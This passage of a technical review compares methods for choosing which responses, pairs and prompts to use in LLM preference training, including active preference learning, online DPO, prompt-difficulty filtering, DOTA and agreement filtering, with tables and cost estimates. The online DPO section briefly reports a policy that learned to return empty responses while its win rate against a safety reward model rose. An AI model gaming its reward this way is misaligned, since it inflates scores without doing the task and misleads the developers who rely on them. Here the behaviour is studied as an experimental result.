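If the lowest-scoring responses are near-copies of one failure, the first rule wastes most of its choices. But covering every kind of response can mean rejecting good ones. Suppose one group of four similar answers has rewards of 0.8, another such group has rewards of 0.2, and $k=2$. Clustering and Opt-Select both take one rejected response from each group, so training lowers the probability of a good answer. The weights in Opt-Select do little to prevent this, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no weight can be more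 than 2.7 times another. The earlier MPO experiments suggest the same danger, since a loss that set one response against all the others did not clearly beat DPO.

Gupta and colleagues report that AMPO beat SimPO on AlpacaEval with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method reduces training computation but not labelling or generation. Training on eight of 32 candidates means processing a quarter as many responses, but the developer must still generate, score and embed all 32.

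### Which label would teach the model most?

In active preference learning, the developer works in rounds, each time fitting a model to the existing labels, using it to choose the next pairs, and collecting labels for those pairs. XPO's exploration bonus instead changes which responses the policy generates.

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose estimated margin is closest to zero, where the model can hardly predict the label. Other rules estimate how much information a label would provide. If a reward model is linear in a response's features and $z$ is the difference between two responses' features, a label adds

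$$\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,zz^{\top}$$

to the information matrix, which records how precisely the labels determine the weights. The factor in front is 0.25 for a tie and 0.018 for a margin of 4. A D-optimal design picks the pair that most increases the determinant of this matrix. A third approach estimates the expected effect on the model, usually from the size of the gradient that the pair would produce.

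The pair whose order is most uncertain is sometimes the best one to label. Suppose a reward model has been trained on few comparisons between A and B, and estimates A's margin over B at 0.2, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 1.5. It estimates A's margin over C at 3.0, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5. More labels on A and B would establish which is better. The interval for A and C is wider, but all of it lies above zero, so a label would refine the estimated margin without changing the order.

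Suppose we add a paraphrase of A that is exactly as good as A. After 400 labels comparing the two, people have split evenly, and the interval for the margin runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Uncertainty sampling keeps choosing this pair because its estimated margin is zero, even though each new label is equally likely to favour either response and knowing the answer would not improve the model. The pair D and B gets no labels, although its estimated margin is 0.6 with an interval from −0.4 to 1.6.

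Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine the two considerations. They measure how far a pair's confidence interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero, which is

$$w-|\hat m|$$

for an interval of half-width $w$ around an estimate $\hat m$. This is 1.1 for A and B and −1.5 for A and C. In the second example it is 0.2 for the tie and 0.4 for D and B, so their rule moves on to the useful pair.

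Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many labels. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a margin of $\epsilon$ and the rest with a margin of 1. Always labelling the pair with the widest interval takes about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to order every pair correctly, while their rule takes about $d+1/\epsilon^2$, leaving out constants and logarithms. With $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200. Half of those 200 still go to the near-tie, because Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair correctly. A developer who can tolerate mistakes between almost equal answers should stop earlier.

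### A gain for reward models

Zhao and Jun tested the rule on human labels from Anthropic's HH dataset. They computed embeddings with a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained only a linear scoring layer on them, and requested labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random choice and four other selection rules. The D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to their rule.

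Zhao and Jun also used the trained scorers to pick the best of eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks, and both rated the new rule above all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun express the gain as a percentage of the alternative's own improvement over a random response. If a random response scores 10, the alternative's pick 11 and the new rule's pick 11.1, the reported gain is 10%. A reported gain can therefore reflect quite a small difference between the selected responses.

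On artificial data with 100 pairs and 15 features, Zhao and Jun's other algorithm, which plans whole batches of labels, established the order of more pairs than any alternative at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it concentrated on 40 close pairs that differed along the same direction and measured the others poorly. Zhao and Jun designed the dataset with many such pairs, so it suits their method.

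Selection costs little in this setting. The language model embeds each response once, and later rounds only refit and apply a linear layer.

### No reliable gain in online DPO

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They trained four policies of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, and compared random pairs with an active rule under the same labelling budget. The table shows a selection of their results, as win rates against the starting model averaged over three runs:

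| Task and judge | Policy | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 70.3% | 68.7% |
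| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random choice had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family, where it led by 3 to 19 points.

The clearest benefit of active selection was preventing collapse, though it did not do so reliably. In one run with Gemma-2B and a safety reward model, the policy learned to return empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%. On the harmlessness task with that reward model, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection and did not fall under active selection. On UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, however, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average under both methods. With a weaker judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost nine points under active selection but not under random selection.

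Each cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds with active selection, 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random choice. If the processor costs \$3 an hour, the extra time costs about 14 cents. Saving one human label per cycle would cover that, but with AI labels at 1 cent each, the method would have to save at least 14. Active selection did not reliably save any labels in these experiments, so it would have had little value even if it were cheap to run.

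### Why the two studies differ

The most important difference may be the selection rule. Oh and colleagues first choose the prompts on which the policy's responses have the lowest average log probability, then the pairs with the largest margin in implicit score. Zhao and Jun prefer small estimated margins, other things being equal. Under Bradley–Terry, if the policy's margins are accurate, the DPO weight on a pair after labelling averages 0.5 for a tie but only 0.21 for a margin of 2. Choosing the largest margins therefore tends to select pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Oh and colleagues also do not divide log probability by length when choosing prompts, so their rule favours prompts that lead to long responses.

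The two studies also train different things. A linear layer on frozen embeddings has relatively few weights, and a well-chosen label can help determine a weight that affects many other pairs. Online DPO changes a whole policy through low-rank adapters, and the policy generates new candidates as it improves. Oh and colleagues argue that almost any pair of these candidates is informative because it shows the policy's current behaviour. Their experiments are consistent with this but do not separate its effect from that of the rule's weakness.

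The judge is less likely to explain the difference in results. Zhao and Jun trained on human labels, while Oh and colleagues used labels from models, which a policy can exploit. But active selection did not consistently beat random choice with either weak or strong model judges. Both studies used random choice as the baseline, but Zhao and Jun selected from a fixed public dataset and Oh and colleagues from newly generated responses. Testing Zhao and Jun's rule in online DPO would separate these explanations. Until then, the evidence supports active selection for fitting a small reward model to scarce human labels, and random pairs as the default for online DPO.

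### Removing difficult prompts

Choosing prompts can save more than choosing pairs, because a developer who drops a prompt also avoids labelling and training on its responses. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, rank prompts by the average reward of ten sampled responses and treat a low average as a sign of difficulty. They then train with DPO on the best and worst of five responses. On about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, keeping the easiest 30% beat both the full set and a random 30%:

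| Training prompts | Tülu 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Tülu 3 8B, ArenaHard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4% | 38.8% | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.5% | 34.1% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 23.1% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. They may be optimistic, because Xiao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to compare different shares of prompts, and 30% scored highest. On ArenaHard, the gain over the full set was smaller, at one to two points.

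Sampling more candidates for the difficult prompts did not help. Taking the chosen response from 20 samples instead of five left the Tülu model at 33.2% to 33.6%, slightly below the 34.4% from ordinary training. Training on easy prompts first did not help either. These results suggest that giving hard prompts more responses may not help, although methods that do this usually have a program to confirm a rare correct answer.

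The effect also depends on the policy. With equal numbers of prompts, the Tülu model scored 24.2% when trained on the hardest quarter and 29.5% when trained on easier prompts. The stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 34.3% and 34.8%, which are too close to distinguish. A developer with a capable model may gain nothing by discarding hard prompts.

Average reward is also an uncertain measure of difficulty. Under Bradley–Terry, comparisons within a prompt don't determine the overall level of its scores, so a reward model may rate one prompt's answers higher for reasons unrelated to quality. Xiao and colleagues found some evidence in the measure's favour. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, sorted into four levels, agreed with theirs in more than 85% of cases, and the rankings from two policies had a correlation of about 0.68.

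Ranking all the prompts takes about 610,000 responses. Ordinary training on the full set takes 305,000, and training on a random 30% takes about 92,000. Compared with training on the full set, the method cuts training by 70% but at least doubles the number of responses generated. It makes most sense when people label the final pairs, or when the developer can reuse a ranking from another model.

### Choosing prompts before generating responses

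*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DOTA, a procedure that works in rounds and generates responses for only a small subset of the prompts. It favours prompts whose response pairs are likely to change the policy most, judged by the size of the gradient. A small gradient suggests that the policy has already learned the preference, even if the reward model gives the two responses very different scores.

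Computing the exact DPO gradient requires passes through both the policy and the reference model. In online training the two models stay close, so Zhang and colleagues drop the reference term and estimate the gradient from the policy's log probabilities for the two responses, which takes one pass through the current policy. On Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, their method, DOTA, cut total computation by a factor of three without reducing performance across 13 tasks. That total includes generation, training and other computation.

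The factor of three is relative to using every question, but in the experiments on prompt difficulty, training on a random 30% lowered the AlpacaEval score by only about one point. DOTA's selection rule should therefore be judged by how much it improves on a random third of the questions. Selecting for large gradients can also favour labelling errors, because DPO gives a pair more weight when a wrong label contradicts the policy's correct ranking.

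### Keeping responses on which evaluators agree

Filtering by agreement targets those errors. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) used Mistral 7B to generate four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored each response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy checked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 from every score. The filter kept a response as good if all three scores were at least 7, and as bad if all three were at most 4, provided the scores had low variance. Scores of 9, 8 and 7 pass, for example. Only 1,871 of 54,236 responses passed, and the researchers used KTO to train on them because it does not need paired responses.

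| Mistral 7B | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| Random 1,871 responses | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| Filtered 1,871 responses | 7.50 | 57.3% |

On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scores, training on the filtered subset improved the model by only 0.09. Most of the difference between the two subsets arises because training on the random one made the model worse. The gain in following instructions is more convincing, because a program checks the answers. GPT-4o also preferred the model trained on the filtered subset to one trained with SimPO on 10,000 pairs, by 50% to 27% with the rest tied. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the filtered data lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.85 to 7.80.

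It is unclear which part of the filter matters. Three scores between 7 and 10 can hardly vary enough to fail the variance test, yet Yao and colleagues report that removing the test more than doubled the number of accepted responses. Checking for agreement among copies of one model also cannot reveal mistakes they all make. Replacing the copies with GPT-4o-mini changed about a quarter of the selected set but left the MT-Bench score almost the same, at 7.46, so the result does not depend on one evaluator.

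The four models made about 217,000 evaluations, or 116 for every response kept. The whole process took 13.8 hours of processor time, including 0.6 hours of training. If generation and evaluation time scales with the number of responses, producing and training on a random set of 1,871 would take about 1.1 hours.
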